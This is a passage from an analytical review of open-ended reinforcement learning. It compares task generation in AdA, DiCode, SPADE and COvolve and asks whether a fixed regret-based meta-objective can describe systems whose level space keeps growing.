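Running out of tasks is an unlikely explanation too. Before training, the team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks for AdA, drawn from more than 10^40 possibilities. A version of robust PLR then chose among them by approximate regret. The main single-player run lasted 100 billion steps and each attempt at a task took at least 75 steps, so the student made at most 1.3 billion attempts and practised no more than about a twentieth of the pool.

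The variety of tasks still mattered. Networks of the same size scored higher when they trained on the full pool of tasks than on a pool of 200 million, and the larger network gained more. Enlarging the network also helped less when the tasks were simple. The task space and the student therefore each seem to limit the gains from enlarging the other.

Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended with a horizon of about a month. They treat the artefacts as copies of the agent saved during training, and the observer as a person trying to predict what each copy can do. They infer from the published results that novelty begins to level off after that time, and say that with ten times the computing power AdA would almost certainly not be open-ended. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on performance scores, and nobody asked people to make the predictions that the definition is about.

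### Levels written as code

Both XLand projects combined parts that people had built in advance. More recent systems have a language model write each level as a program, which can include new rules as well as new layouts. An early example is OMNI-EPIC (2024), which, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), generates the code for an environment and its ending conditions, then uses a model of what is interesting to keep tasks that are both learnable and new. The model that judges the tasks doesn't learn during this process, so it stays fixed even as the tasks change.

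*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* presents DiCode, a method in which a language model writes levels for the survival game Craftax as programs. The programs can change the terrain, the student's starting equipment, how combat works and what it takes to reach a new dungeon floor. Each level's goal is a combination of achievements that already exist in the game. The archive of programs grows throughout training, and the language model bases each new level on an earlier one and on the student's recent results.

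DiCode's archive keeps growing, but the method has a single explicit objective that its designers chose at the start, which is to do well in the ordinary game. The student spends 20% of its training steps in that game. After two billion steps, its average return was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training with no curriculum. It defeated gnome warriors, an enemy found deep in the dungeon, in about 15% of test games, while students trained by the other methods never did.

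A steady supply of new programs didn't help on its own. When the researchers hid the student's results and the earlier level from the language model, it still wrote new levels, but the average return fell to 41.12. Hughes and colleagues' definition also separates these two versions. A language model that has finished training and always receives the same instructions has a fixed distribution of outputs, which an observer could eventually learn. The full version of DiCode can keep shifting that distribution because its instructions change with the student.

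The researchers measured return, not novelty, so we don't know how long the levels would have kept seeming new to an observer. They also acknowledge that the language model can rearrange the game's world but can't add mechanics that the game engine doesn't support.

*SPADE* leaves less fixed. A single language model learns both to write complete environments in Python, including the rules for reward, and to act in them. *SPADE* still fixes the formula that rewards the model for its designs, the checks that each program must pass, a list of six skills to exercise, and a collection of 15,000 documents from which the model takes ideas.

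The paper presents the method as a form of minimax regret, but estimated regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the student's success rate is to the 40–60% range. The largest model averaged 58.3 on eight tests of reasoning and coding, compared with 53.0 after training on a fixed collection of environments. The share of environments that the model won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third.

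*SPADE* also measures variety directly, on a scale where 1 means that all the environments are different. The score was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. A version that had the documents, but no designer training or memory of past environments, scored 0.70. Nearly all the variety therefore came from text that people had written, and the supply of text was fixed. The score measures how much environments differ from one another, not whether later ones are harder to predict. The main run produced only about 2,400 environments, which is too few to learn much about the long term.

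Sigaud and colleagues distinguish first-order open-ended problems, where all the goals come from a single goal space, from second-order problems, where the process also keeps generating new goal spaces. PAIRED, PLR, ACCEL and DiCode are first-order at most. *SPADE* could be classed as either. It looks closer to second-order because each program defines its own states, actions and rewards, but we could just as well treat the set of all Python programs as one space, which would make *SPADE* first-order.

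### Can F keep up with a growing level space?

Someone who thinks these systems minimise F can argue the same way, by letting Θ include every level that the system could ever generate. F is then a maximum over a fixed set, and the growth we see during training is only the gradual discovery of levels that were in Θ from the start.

This works well for AdA because the team drew up the whole pool of tasks in advance. In XLand, Θ would have to include every other player that training could produce, but a designer could still define that set by fixing the network's design. Growth in the number of levels is therefore not in itself an objection to F.

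The move is much less useful when the programs can define the rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one family of programs gives a reward of 1 for guessing a hidden n-digit password at the first attempt. There are 10^n possible passwords, so any student must have a probability of at most 10^−n of guessing at least one of them. A policy with that password built in would get a reward of 1, so the student's regret is at least 1 − 10^−n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, F equals 1 for every student. F is still well defined and fixed in advance, but it can't be used to rank students.

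*SPADE*'s equilibrium proof avoids this problem by assuming that one policy is optimal in every environment. The program format doesn't guarantee this, and the paper's own sample program is a word game that hides the answer from the student. In practice, password games would earn the designer little reward, because the student would almost never win them and most of the reward depends on a success rate near one half. The system would therefore tend to avoid the levels that determine F, so F would be a poor guide to what it generates.

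A more modest option is to take the maximum over only the levels generated so far. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with returns instead of regret. A language model writes both the levels and the policies as Python code. In each round, it writes several policies for the latest level, and the best one joins the collection. The program then tests every policy on every level and finds the mixture of policies whose lowest success rate on any level is highest. The language model then writes several variations on the latest level, and the one on which this mixture does worst becomes the next level.

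Suppose the first policy succeeds 90% of the time on level A, the only level so far. A new level B then appears, on which this policy succeeds 20% of the time. The language model writes a second policy that succeeds 40% of the time on A and 80% on B. The best mixture of the two policies uses the first in 4/11 of episodes and succeeds about 58% of the time on either level. The worst-case score has fallen from 90% to 58%, although the system still has the first policy and has added a second. The two scores can't be compared as steps towards one goal, because the first covers only level A and the second covers both levels.

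XLand's training similarly judged agents against the best mixture of agents trained so far. If an agent earns 300 on a game where the best mixture earns 400, its relative score is 75%. If later agents raise the best to 600, the same agent's score drops to 50%. Stooke and colleagues chose this measure so that agents could keep improving without maximising a single objective. Even if the reference is seen as a changing estimate of something fixed, the best possible score on each game, the objective is not a single number. The researchers counted one agent as better than another only if it did at least as well at every level of the ranking they compared, which left many pairs of agents unranked.

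In *COvolve*, the final set of levels also depends on the run, because the language model's outputs vary and each new level depends on the earlier policies. Two runs from the same starting level could therefore give the same policy different worst-case scores. This worst-case score isn't a fixed meta-objective, because nobody could write down the function that computes it before training. It would match the worst case over all possible levels only if the run generated the levels that determine that worst case, and a search that always modifies the latest level may never reach them.
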